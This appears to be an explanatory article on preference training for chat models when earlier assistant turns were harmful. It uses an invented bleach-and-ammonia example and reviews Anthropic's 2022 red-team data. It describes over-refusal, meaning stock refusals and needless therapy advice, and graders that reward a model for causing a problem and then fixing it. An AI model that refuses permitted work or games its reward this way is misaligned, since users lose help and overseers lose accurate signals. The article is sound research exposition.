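# Training on final-turn preferences when earlier assistant turns were already harmful

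## How conversations become preference data

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a chat model. A developer starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation, collects pairs of replies to the same conversation, marks the better reply in each pair, and trains the model to produce replies more like the better ones. When the conversation has several turns, the two replies usually come at the end and share all the earlier turns, including the assistant's. In safety data, some of those earlier assistant turns are harmful, so the model is trained on replies to a conversation that has already gone wrong.

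In an invented example, a user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the assistant recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based glass cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. The user does so and writes back that their eyes are stinging. An annotator then compares two candidate replies. Reply A takes back the earlier advice, tells the user to get into fresh air at once, and gives the number of a poison helpline. Reply B says that strong cleaners always sting a little and suggests scrubbing faster. The annotator marks A as better.

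A model trained on that mark might learn *recovery*, which means behaving well from a bad point in the conversation onward, in this case by getting the user out of the bathroom. It might also, or instead, learn *avoidance*, which means not producing the harmful turn in the first place, in this case by recommending only diluted bleach. But the annotator judged only the second reply, and it is not obvious that training on that judgement changes how the model writes the first.

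The *history* of a reply is everything in the conversation before it, including the assistant's own turns. A *flawed history* contains at least one assistant turn that was harmful or wrong, such as the mixing advice.

### From a label to a trained model

The mould conversation, with its two replies and its label, is a *comparison*. This comparison is a *final-turn preference* because the two versions differ only in the last assistant turn and the annotator judged only that turn. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, points out that the reply chosen as better is often not correct in any absolute sense. The model can still learn from the ranking when every reply is wrong. Reply A would still have been preferred to B if it had told the user to open a window and keep scrubbing.

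Often no person labels the replies. *TurnWise* (2026), a study of how models cope with longer conversations, added synthetic multi-turn pairs to the preference data of the open model Olmo 3 and labelled each reply according to which model wrote it. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred replies and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rejected ones. In another version, a large Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred replies and a very small one wrote the rejected ones. Olmo 3's original preference data already included synthetic multi-turn conversations because, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), users commonly need a model to handle several turns.

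In training, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible reply *y* a probability π(*y* | *x*), given the history *x*. Learning from a comparison means changing those probabilities, which developers do in two standard ways.

The older route goes through a *preference model*, also known as a reward model. This is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that turns a history and a reply into a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to labels. Write *y*<sub>c</sub> for the chosen reply and *y*<sub>r</sub> for the rejected one:

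$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores −0.5, the difference is 2, and the formula gives a probability of about 88% that an annotator prefers A. Training the preference model means minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>)) over all comparisons.

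Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction, so taking ten points off both leaves it at 88%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two scoring functions predict the same preferences, and lead to the same best policy, if they differ only by an amount that depends on *x*. The annotator may be appalled by the mixing advice in the flawed history, but that advice is part of *x*, so any penalty for it lowers the scores of A and B equally and cannot show up in the label.

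Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the score as a reward. The policy writes a reply to a history from the dataset, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

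Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this stage, the KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from it, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants at Anthropic this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert notes that the standard form is a one-step problem, in which each episode consists of one prompt and one completion, and the completion doesn't influence the next prompt. The policy is scored on its answer to the user with the stinging eyes, and whether the user then left the room doesn't affect the score.

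The newer route, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives *r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π\*(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*). Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the *Z* terms, which depend only on the history, cancel. What remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

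$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference, both ratios are 1, and the loss on the mould comparison is log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the policy towards A and away from B, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B lowers the loss only to 0.63, so it can still fall much further.

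The loss depends only on the gap between A and B, so a model can get better at this comparison while becoming less likely to write reply A. This weakness bears directly on recovery. Lambert describes a common pattern in which both replies become less likely, but the rejected one drops further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to replies that are not in the data.

### Cutting a conversation into examples

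A language model takes in one continuous text, so software called a chat template wraps each message in markers for its role (system, user or assistant), joins the messages, and adds a final marker to open the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. The mould question, the mixing advice and the complaint about stinging eyes become one long prompt, the *x* in the formulas above.

One conversation can yield several prompts through what Lambert calls unrolling. A conversation of *N* turns becomes *N* examples, each with one assistant reply to produce, everything earlier as context, and everything later removed. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes building preference data this way, with one example for each assistant message. The mould conversation would give two examples. In the first, the prompt is the question about tiles, and the comparison is between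 ways of answering it. In the second, the prompt ends with the message about stinging eyes, and the comparison is between A and B.

The example that starts from the tiles question would directly train the model to avoid the mixing advice. But it needs an alternative reply to compare with that advice and a label saying which is preferred, and often nobody has collected either. Lambert writes that in real use, people normally give a preference only on the final prompt. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers commonly apply single-turn methods to multi-turn datasets by treating everything up to the last user message as one large context and optimising only the last reply. *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, did this with Anthropic's dialogue data.

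When annotators compare replies at every turn, the conversation usually continues with the reply they chose. In the interface that Bai and colleagues built, crowdworkers saw two replies, picked one, and wrote their next message underneath it, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. If annotators are told to pick the better reply, this process also keeps the worse one out of the conversation history. For example, had the assistant offered diluted bleach as an alternative to the mixture, the annotator would have picked it, and the mixture would not have stung anyone's eyes.

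Preference data still includes conversations with flawed earlier assistant turns. Sometimes both candidate replies were bad, and the annotator continued with the less bad one. Sometimes the conversation comes from a log, where nobody chose between replies. And sometimes annotators kept the more harmful reply because they were instructed to, as crowdworkers did for Anthropic's 2022 red-team data.

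How the mixing advice in the prompt affects training depends on *masking*, which means leaving some tokens (the word fragments that a model predicts one at a time) out of the training loss. The model still uses masked text as context, but its predictions of that text do not count. Lambert describes two common choices for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example replies. One masks everything except the final assistant turn. The other masks only the user's messages, so every assistant turn counts. With a flawed history, the second choice would be a serious mistake because it would train the model to write the mixing advice word for word. For preference data, the practice is to mask all the previous turns.

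In plain DPO the mask makes no difference, provided the two versions share exactly the same history. The log-probability of a whole conversation is the log-probability of the history plus that of the reply given the history. The history's part is the same for A and B, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. (It would not cancel in variants such as SimPO, which average over tokens, if A and B had different lengths.) With or without the mask, the DPO loss contains no term for how likely the model is to recommend the mixture. The same weights produce every turn, so an update on A and B may well shift the answer to the tiles question too, but the loss doesn't measure that shift or set its direction.

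### Judging a turn, judging a conversation

The annotator who preferred A to B gave a *turn-level label*, a judgement of a single assistant turn. A *conversation-level label* is a judgement of the whole exchange. The mould conversation would be rated poorly at that level even if it ended with reply A, because a conversation in which nobody inhaled gas would be better.

The two kinds of label can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that raters often cannot tell how good a turn is until they see what follows. Their example is a chatbot that asks for more details when it could have answered directly. If the assistant had first asked which products the user had under the sink, a rater who saw only that turn might have marked it down as unhelpful.

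A conversation-level label does not show which turn was responsible for it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which earlier turn is responsible for a good or bad result later. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, divides the problem into finding the critical turn and then finding the tokens within it that mattered. Suppose the mould conversation ends with reply A and gets a low mark. If that mark is spread evenly across the turns, training discourages the rescue as much as the mistake.

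The standard tool for doing better is the *Q-value*, the total reward expected from giving a certain reply now and following the policy afterwards. The Q-value of the last reply in a conversation is just its reward, because no replies follow it. The Q-value of an earlier reply also includes the expected rewards of later replies. The mixing advice has a poor Q-value under any sensible reward, but it is higher if the policy would go on to write reply A than if it would write reply B.

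It also matters which model wrote the history. An *on-policy history* is one that the model in training produced itself. In the tile example, that model would have recommended the mixture. An *offline history* comes from a stored dataset, where a different model may have given the advice. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between static settings, where the transcript is fixed and the model's reply doesn't affect later turns, and interactive ones, where the next user message depends on the reply.

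The term "on-policy" can mislead here, because people who work with preference data also use it more loosely, for replies that come from the current family of models. Replies can also be on-policy when the history before them is not. In the single-turn set-up that Gao and colleagues describe, the policy writes both candidate replies afresh, but the history comes from the offline dataset. A model trained this way may practise recovering from bleach-and-ammonia advice it would never have given and get no practice with the errors it does make. This mismatch between training and use is called *covariate shift*.

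## What a final-turn comparison can change: a two-turn example

In the mould conversation, we can measure how often a model recommends the mixture and how often it makes matters worse after doing so. The comparison between replies A and B concerns the second rate. Whether it can also affect the first depends on how the loss is calculated and how the model stores what it learns.

### How bad the history was

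Any score from a preference model can be split into a part that depends only on the history and a part that depends on the reply as well:

$$r(x,y) = g(x) + a(x,y)$$

The labels depend only on the difference between two scores, so *g*(*x*) cancels whenever both replies share a history. Suppose the preference model scores A at −6 and B at −8. In a cleaner conversation, where the assistant recommended diluted bleach, it scores two candidate replies at 3 and 1. The gap is 2 in both conversations, so the model predicts the same 88% probability that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring reply. Another preference model that swapped these pairs of scores between the conversations would fit the labels equally well. More comparisons of this kind, or more careful annotators, wouldn't help to choose between the two models.

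Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification problem and note that determining a single set of scores usually requires an extra constraint. One constraint they describe from earlier work shifts the scores to average zero for every prompt, which reduces the variance of the reward. After that shift, an average reply to the user with stinging eyes scores the same as an average reply in a conversation where nothing went wrong.

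If the policy writes only the last reply, *x* is given and *g*(*x*) doesn't change which policy is best. But if the policy also writes the earlier turns, its replies help determine which history *x* it ends up in, and *g*(*x*) is what would make one history worse than another. Final-turn comparisons can't determine *g*(*x*), so the policy can't learn from them which histories to avoid.

Using Q-values in place of rewards does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues subtract the Q-values of two replies to the same history, so the term that depends only on the history still cancels. Measuring how bad a history is requires comparing different histories, for example by comparing two whole conversations, but this complicates the algebra. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) compares whole trajectories, and the normalising constant *Z* then appears at every turn.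 If the better trajectory has three turns and the worse one has five, the constants no longer cancel directly, so the paper normalises by length.

### Shared turns in the DPO loss

A shared history also drops out of the plain DPO loss, with or without a mask, and so it drops out of the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the weights. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) show this token by token in *TAB-PO*. At every position before the two texts first differ, the same token follows the same prefix, so its two contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. The researchers were training models to extract structured records, where the better and worse outputs can share long stretches of text. The cancellation was a problem for them because, when the model gave a correct token in a shared opening stretch a low probability, DPO did nothing to raise it.

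In the mould conversation, the same cancellation would apply to any opening words the two replies share. If A and B both began with "I'm sorry to hear that", those words would get no update. The cancellation stops after the first difference, even for words that both replies contain, because the text before those words is different.

Most software doesn't rely on the cancellation. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to append each reply to the shared history, run both full sequences through the model, and extract only the replies' log-probabilities.

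What the software counts matters more when the loss is length-normalised, meaning that it averages the log-ratio, log(π / π<sub>ref</sub>), over tokens instead of summing it. Developers do this because a sum lets a long reply gain a large margin through length alone. The variant is common, and it is the default in the training code that allenai's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* documents. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, tried it alongside plain DPO and SimPO and found that only the length-normalised variant improved on the starting checkpoint overall.

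If the average includes the history, the cancellation fails. Let the history have *n*<sub>h</sub> tokens and a summed log-ratio of *H*, and let the two replies have *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> tokens. The history then contributes this much to the margin between A and B:

$$\frac{H}{n_h+n_A} - \frac{H}{n_h+n_B} = H\,\frac{n_B-n_A}{(n_h+n_A)(n_h+n_B)}$$

If the history has 200 tokens, reply A has 100 and reply B has 50, then each token of A has a weight of 1/300 in the margin and each history token has a weight of −1/1500. Training would therefore push the history's tokens down a fifth as hard as it pushes A's tokens up. The history includes the mixing advice, so the result would look like avoidance, but the only cause is that A is longer than B. If A were shorter than B, the sign would flip and training would make the mixing advice more likely.

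Masking the history removes the effect. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, defines its average over the response tokens only. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation describes a version that divides by the number of unmasked tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning has no second conversation to subtract, so a model trained on unmasked transcripts imitates their harmful turns. If half the transcripts in a dataset opened with harmful advice, a model that imitated the dataset perfectly would do the same half the time, even if every transcript ended with an excellent rescue.

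Preference training often includes a supervised step of this kind. When the model that produced the replies is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred replies. Hugging Face's trainer can also add a supervised term to the preference loss. In both cases, the target is the preferred reply, given the history. But if an implementation omitted the mask, the supervised loss would also train the model to give the mixing advice, although the DPO loss would not.

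### A policy stored as a table

The loss contains no term for the first reply, but an update aimed at the second reply could still change the first. To see where such a change would have to come from, imagine a policy stored as a table, with one row for each possible history and one entry in the row for each possible reply. The question about tiles has one row, and the longer conversation that ends with stinging eyes has another. Training on A and B changes entries only in the second row, so the probability that the first reply recommends the mixture never changes. The first and second turns never share a row, because their histories differ in length. Gao and colleagues rely on the same fact in their theoretical analysis, treating histories with different numbers of turns as separate sets of states.

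A neural network has no rows, and every reply depends on the same weights. Write *x*<sub>1</sub> for the tiles question, *y*<sub>1</sub> for the mixing advice and *x*<sub>2</sub> for the history that ends with stinging eyes. A small DPO step of size η on the comparison between A and B changes the log-probability of the mixing advice by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\delta)\;\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_1)\cdot\big[\nabla \log \pi(A \mid x_2) - \nabla \log \pi(B \mid x_2)\big]$$

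Here δ is the current margin between A and B, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. The dot product measures how far the weight changes that favour A over B overlap with those that make the mixing advice more likely. It is zero for a table but can have either sign for a network. If the update strengthens a link between ammonia, bleach and danger, the mixing advice should become less likely. If it mostly strengthens a habit of giving brisk, confident instructions, the advice could become more likely. Any effect on earlier turns comes through shared parameters, and its size and direction have to be measured by experiment. For instance, *MM-ReCoder* (2026) found that training only the second of two attempts at writing code for charts also improved the first.

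### Two replies, three probabilities

Suppose a conversation has two assistant replies, each either harmful or safe. The first is harmful with probability 0.4. The second is harmful with probability 0.8 if the first was harmful and 0.1 if the first was safe. These numbers are invented.

Out of 100 conversations, 40 begin with a harmful reply, and 32 of those continue with another. Of the 60 that begin with a safe reply, 6 end with a harmful one. So 46 conversations contain at least one harmful reply, and there are 40 + 32 + 6 = 78 harmful replies in total, or 0.78 per conversation.

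If we treat the policy as a table, training can change one probability without changing the others. Recovery training cuts the probability of a harmful second reply after a harmful first reply from 0.8 to 0.1, so the second reply is as safe after a harmful start as after a safe one. Avoidance training cuts the probability of a harmful first reply from 0.4 to 0.05 and leaves the 0.8 unchanged.

| Training | First reply harmful | Last reply harmful | Any harm in the conversation | Harmful replies per conversation |
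|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 38% | 46% | 0.78 |
| Recovery | 40% | 10% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Avoidance | 5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 0.185 |
| Both | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 0.15 |

With *p* for the probability of a harmful first reply, and *q*<sub>h</sub> and *q*<sub>s</sub> for the probability of a harmful second reply after a harmful and a safe start, the last two columns are

$$P(\text{any harm}) = 1-(1-p)(1-q_s), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{harmful replies}] = p\,(1+q_h) + (1-p)\,q_s$$

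The first formula doesn't contain *q*<sub>h</sub>, the only number that recovery training changes. A conversation that opened with a harmful reply counts as harmful whatever follows, so the share stays at 46% even if recovery is perfect.

Recovery training still removes 28 of the 78 harmful replies, and those 28 would have reached users who were already in trouble. Training through avoidance alone would have to cut the first-turn rate from 0.4 to about 0.235 to remove as many.

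The choice of test also affects which method appears to work better. Counting both replies, harm occurs in 46% of conversations after recovery training and 14.5% after avoidance training. A developer who checked only the last reply would find harm in 10% and 13.5%, respectively, and would conclude that recovery training had worked better.

Real models generalise between histories, so recovery training would also shift the first-turn rate of 0.4 and the 0.1 rate of harm after a harmless first turn. If it lowered the first-turn rate to 0.3, the share of conversations with harm would fall to 37%, with an average of 0.40 harmful replies per conversation. If it raised the first-turn rate to 0.5, the share would rise to 55%, but the average would be 0.60, still below the original 0.78. The average would return to 0.78 only if the first-turn rate reached 0.68. A developer who tracked only this average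 could therefore miss a large rise in harmful first replies.

The example also has only two kinds of reply, so any probability the harmful replies lose must go to safe ones. In a real model, some of the probability taken from reply B might instead go to a reply that ignores the stinging eyes and offers ventilation tips for next winter.

### What the grader rewards

The recovery and avoidance training above each changed one turn directly. Multi-turn reinforcement learning can instead use a reward from the end of a conversation to train the first reply, through that reply's Q-value. Whether this teaches avoidance depends on what the grader rewards.

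Suppose the grader scores only the last reply, giving 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. Before recovery training, the expected reward is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 after a harmful first reply and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 after a safe one, so training would strongly discourage the mixing advice. After recovery training, the expected reward is 0.9 in both cases. The model then has no incentive to avoid a harmful first reply and can keep giving one 40% of the time without losing reward. In general, this grader penalises harmful first replies less as the model gets better at recovering from them.

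So the order of training matters. A model that learns avoidance first learns it while the gap is still the full 0.7. If it learns avoidance and recovery together, the gap shrinks as recovery improves, and the final first-turn rate depends on which one it learns faster.

This grader also gives two different models the same average reward. Recovery training raises the average from 0.62 to 0.90, and so does perfect avoidance with no improvement in recovery. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar tie for models that get two attempts at a problem. It finds "at least two equally good solutions" on the training data. The model can improve from the first attempt to the second, or it can give the best possible first answer and leave it unchanged. Ordinary training drifted towards the latter, so in that case the model failed to learn recovery.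 The paper's method, SCoRe, therefore begins with a stage that rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's. In the invented example, that would mean reducing the 0.8 while keeping the 0.4 fixed. A later stage trains both attempts together.

The result is different if the grader subtracts 1 for every harmful reply. Before recovery training, a harmful first reply has an expected score of −1.8, with −1 for the reply itself and −0.8 for the harm likely to follow. A safe first reply scores −0.1 on average. Recovery training raises the expected score of a harmful first reply to −1.1 and leaves that of a safe one at −0.1. The gap shrinks from 1.7 to 1.0, so the incentive to avoid a harmful first reply is weaker but still large.

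Both graders fit one formula. If *c* is what the grader charges for a harmful first reply in itself, the advantage of a safe first reply is

$$c + q_h - q_s$$

Recovery training can bring *q*<sub>h</sub> − *q*<sub>s</sub> down to zero, but it doesn't change *c*. The grader that looks only at the last reply has *c* = 0, which is sometimes right. If an assistant gives the wrong release date for a film and corrects it in the next message, little damage remains, so how often this happens hardly matters. But the mould user has already breathed in the gas by the time reply A arrives. A sensible value for *c* is the harm that remains after a quick correction, which a grader can't work out from the last reply alone.

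A grader meant to encourage recovery can make *c* negative by accident if it rewards improvement, because it then rewards the model for causing a problem and fixing it. Suppose the reward is the second reply's score minus the first's, with 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. The average reward is then 0.2 after a harmful first reply and −0.1 after a safe one, since a conversation that starts well has no room to improve. After recovery training, the values are 0.9 and −0.1.

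Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, where they trained small models to write a program and then revise it. When they rewarded only the improvement between attempts, training often lowered the quality of the first attempt. When they rewarded only the second attempt's score, the models failed to learn to correct themselves. They settled on a compromise that works out to the second score minus half the first.

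In the invented example, that compromise would favour a safe first reply before recovery training (0.4 to 0.2) and a harmful one afterwards (0.9 to 0.4). Their models never became good enough at recovery for this switch to happen. On a benchmark of short Python problems, their Qwen model got 55% of first attempts wrong and fixed a fifth of those, while 96% of its correct first attempts stayed correct. If each attempt either passes or fails, a correct first attempt earned about 0.46 on average under their reward and a wrong one about 0.20. If the model had fixed half its mistakes, a wrong first attempt would have earned slightly more than a correct one.

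### Comparisons at the first turn

Methods that train only on final-turn preferences don't use any of these values for the first reply, because they don't train that reply directly. Adding a first-turn comparison to the dataset, such as diluted bleach against the mixture, can directly train the policy to avoid the mixture. This would work even for a policy stored as a table.

The label also stays valid as the model gets better at recovery, because annotators judge the mixing advice before anyone has acted on it, regardless of how well the model would handle the aftermath. Such labels are one way to supply *c* in the formula above without grading whole conversations.

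Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from the first assistant turn onward. Their preference models were, if anything, slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later turns, which had nearly constant accuracy, so first-turn preferences were no harder to learn in their data. A developer who kept only the last comparison from each multi-turn conversation would discard the first-turn comparisons.

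A first-turn comparison teaches avoidance only if one reply is harmful and the other is safe. When both recommend dangerous mixtures, the label favours the milder one. If the model gave harmful replies 40% of the time and two replies were sampled independently, 48% of pairs would contain one harmful and one safe reply, 36% would contain two safe ones and 16% two harmful ones. Once avoidance training had lowered the harmful rate to 5%, fewer than 10% of pairs would contain one of each.

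## Anthropic's 2022 red-team data, where the more harmful reply was kept

Bai and colleagues had some crowdworkers ask Anthropic's models for help with ordinary tasks and pick the more helpful of two replies at every turn. Others did red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find where it fails, and picked the more harmful reply. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve while red-team conversations tended to get worse. As a result, a comparison from late in an attack often follows flawed earlier replies.

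### Why the worse reply stayed

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked red-team workers to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide what counted as harmful. Workers were told to stick to one topic for about four turns and then rate the success of their attack from 0 to 4. The red team had 324 members, all in the United States, but about 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks.

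Showing two replies gave a worker twice as many chances to catch the model misbehaving, and each choice produced a labelled pair for training. Continuing from the more harmful reply helped the worker's attack. Bai and colleagues wanted workers to be able to fully trick and exploit the models, which suited other Anthropic research on harmfulness.

Suppose a red-teamer had started the mould conversation, and the model had offered both diluted bleach and the toxic mixture. The red-teamer would have picked the mixture, adding it to the conversation history. In training, diluted bleach would count as the better reply, because Anthropic trained its preference models to give the less harmful reply the higher score. At the next turn, the red-teamer would pick reply B, so B would stay in the conversation and A would count as the better reply. The dataset would then contain reply A, but no example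 of what a good assistant should say when the user pushes back after A.

Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons in stages, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters:

| Stage | What wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if a prompt full of exemplary conversations came before every chat | 44,000 | 42,000 |
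| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a preference model selecting from several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

They left out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. The red-team part of the base set has about four comparisons per conversation, so it comes from something like 10,000 conversations. About a quarter of its comparisons concern the assistant's first reply. Only the user's opening message comes before that reply, so these comparisons can train avoidance directly if one of the two replies was safe.

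The worker's choice of which reply to keep affects how quickly harmful replies accumulate in the conversation history. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 40% of the time, as in the invented two-turn example, and, for simplicity, that this rate stays constant throughout a conversation. A worker who keeps the more harmful of two replies keeps a safe one only when both are safe, so 64% of kept replies are harmful. By the fourth turn, after three assistant replies, 95% of histories contain at least one harmful reply. If the worker kept the less harmful reply instead, 16% of kept replies would be harmful, and 41% of fourth-turn histories would contain at least one.

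Rejection sampling could have produced much less harmful histories, even though the worker still kept the more harmful of the two replies shown. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the system generated 16 replies to each red-team message and showed the worker only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. Less than 5% of the red-team comparisons came from conversations that used rejection sampling.

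### Flawed histories as prompts

For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues removed the two replies from each comparison and used the rest as a prompt. They took 137,000 prompts from the base and rejection-sampling data and added 369,000 that a large language model had written to imitate good human queries. A prompt from the fourth turn of a red-team attack would therefore include three assistant turns, each chosen as the worse of a pair, and the preference model would score only the policy's new fourth turn. They planned to let later policies write several turns, but this would have required another model to write the user's turns.

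The policy had not written the earlier turns in these prompts, and the appendix to the paper describes a problem this mismatch can cause. The researchers used preference-model scores to estimate how far RLHF had improved their online models, then had crowdworkers chat with the models and choose between them. The workers' choices showed much less improvement than the researchers had estimated. In the live chats, the models under test wrote every assistant turn, whereas in training each policy had only added the last reply to a conversation that other models had begun. When the researchers ran the same preference model on the live conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared, so they attributed that part to the change in histories, a form of covariate shift. The test covered only helpfulness, and the effect could be larger or smaller for red-team conversations, where the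 stored histories are stranger.

The preference models were nearly as accurate late in a conversation as at its start. But the published curve combines red-team and helpful conversations, so it doesn't show how well the models ranked replies after a harmful turn.

### An assistant that recommends therapy

Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. This made the models much less useful, and Bai and colleagues still found traces of it in their later models.

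To find the cause, the researchers scored one policy throughout its training on held-out helpfulness and red-team prompts separately, and compared its scores with those of the replies in the human-labelled data. The policy's average score ended up in the ordinary range of the data on helpfulness prompts, but on red-team prompts it climbed to the upper tail, where the preference model had been trained on few examples. They concluded that they had over-optimised the policy for harmlessness and probably under-optimised it for helpfulness.

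A policy can probably score very well on red-team prompts with a reply such as "I can't answer that". To do this, it only has to recognise a harmful request, which is easier than learning to be helpful on every topic people ask about. The helpfulness data also conflicted with the red-team data. Preference models trained on only one of the two did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on helpfulness data would usually favour the more harmful reply to a red-teamer.

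According to Bai and colleagues, more red-team data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. If a flat refusal is already the least harmful reply, a model learns it quickly and has little left to improve. They wanted a model that goes further than refusing, which they called a "hostage negotiator": it explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

They argued that their data collection made this very hard to learn. Workers kept choosing the more harmful reply, so beyond the first turn the models "never learned what a *sophisticated* response to a harmful query might be like". The data covered what models should not do but gave no guidance about the best replies. In an earlier footnote, they say that letting conversations get worse was useful for exploring bad behaviour but "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

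Even after a harmful turn, one of the two new replies might be good, and the preference model would learn to favour it. When both were safe, a safe reply would stay in the history whichever the worker chose. But keeping the more harmful reply makes it rare for a conversation to show the assistant declining, the user pressing harder, and the assistant holding its position without becoming curt. An assistant needs practice with such conversations. It also needs practice at taking back help it has already given, and the flawed histories would be useful for that if they came with good replies.

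Bai and colleagues partly fixed the stock replies by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. While training their online model, they measured how often the policy assigned a higher probability to the better reply in a comparison than to the worse one. This rate did not seem to improve on red-team comparisons, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason.

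For future data collection, the researchers planned to have workers choose the best available reply to a harmful request, and they advised other developers to let conversations move in the more beneficial direction too. In an early attempt, workers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply and often made mistakes, so any new collection would need clearer instructions.

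### Other explanations for the stock replies

Bai and colleagues ran no experiment that changed only the histories, so it remains unclear how much the flawed histories contributed to the stock replies. The ease of refusing might be enough to explain them. A flat refusal is as safe an answer to an opening message as to one four turns into an attack, so a policy trained only on opening messages could learn to overuse it in the same way.

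The question workers were asked may also have contributed. They judged only which reply was more harmful. If one reply curtly declined and the other patiently explained the danger, neither was harmful, and a worker had no clear reason to favour the explanation. Some might even have judged it more harmful for discussing the subject. Keeping better replies in the history wouldn't have changed this. Bai and colleagues proposed having workers pick the best reply and continuing the conversation from it. That would change both the question and the history, so if the new data fixed the problem, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

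Anthropic's later Constitutional AI method, published in December 2022, replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels with those of a language model following written principles. It was meant to produce an assistant that explains its objections instead of evading the question.

The quality of the models that wrote the replies is another candidate. Bai and colleagues credit rejection sampling and the online models with filling out the upper end of the helpfulness data, because better models simply write more good replies. Red-teaming got 2,000 comparisons from the former and none from the latter. With so few good replies to choose from, the upper end of the harmlessness data would have been thin whichever reply the workers kept. (The stock replies date from an earlier stage of the project, and the mix of data may have been different then.)

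Adding more helpfulness prompts, the partial fix, doesn't settle the matter either, because it changes the balance of training but leaves every red-team history as it was. The improvement suggests that the balance mattered, but it could have occurred whether the policy had been harmed by bad histories or had learned to refuse as an easy response.

A fairly easy experiment would be to train one assistant on first-turn red-team comparisons and another on the same number of later ones. If the first assistant gave just as many stock replies, flawed histories would not be needed to explain them. A more thorough test would collect new conversations in which workers still click on the more harmful reply but the interface continues from the other one. With only two replies, the label would be the same, so any difference between the trained models would come from the histories. This would also remove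 the instruction that confused workers, although they might enjoy the task less if the conversation continued from the reply they didn't choose.

### What an audit found in the comparisons

Bai and colleagues asked which reply was less harmful, and for two years nobody outside Anthropic systematically checked how many of the preferred replies were good. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues at McGill University and Mila did so in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred red-team replies by hand.

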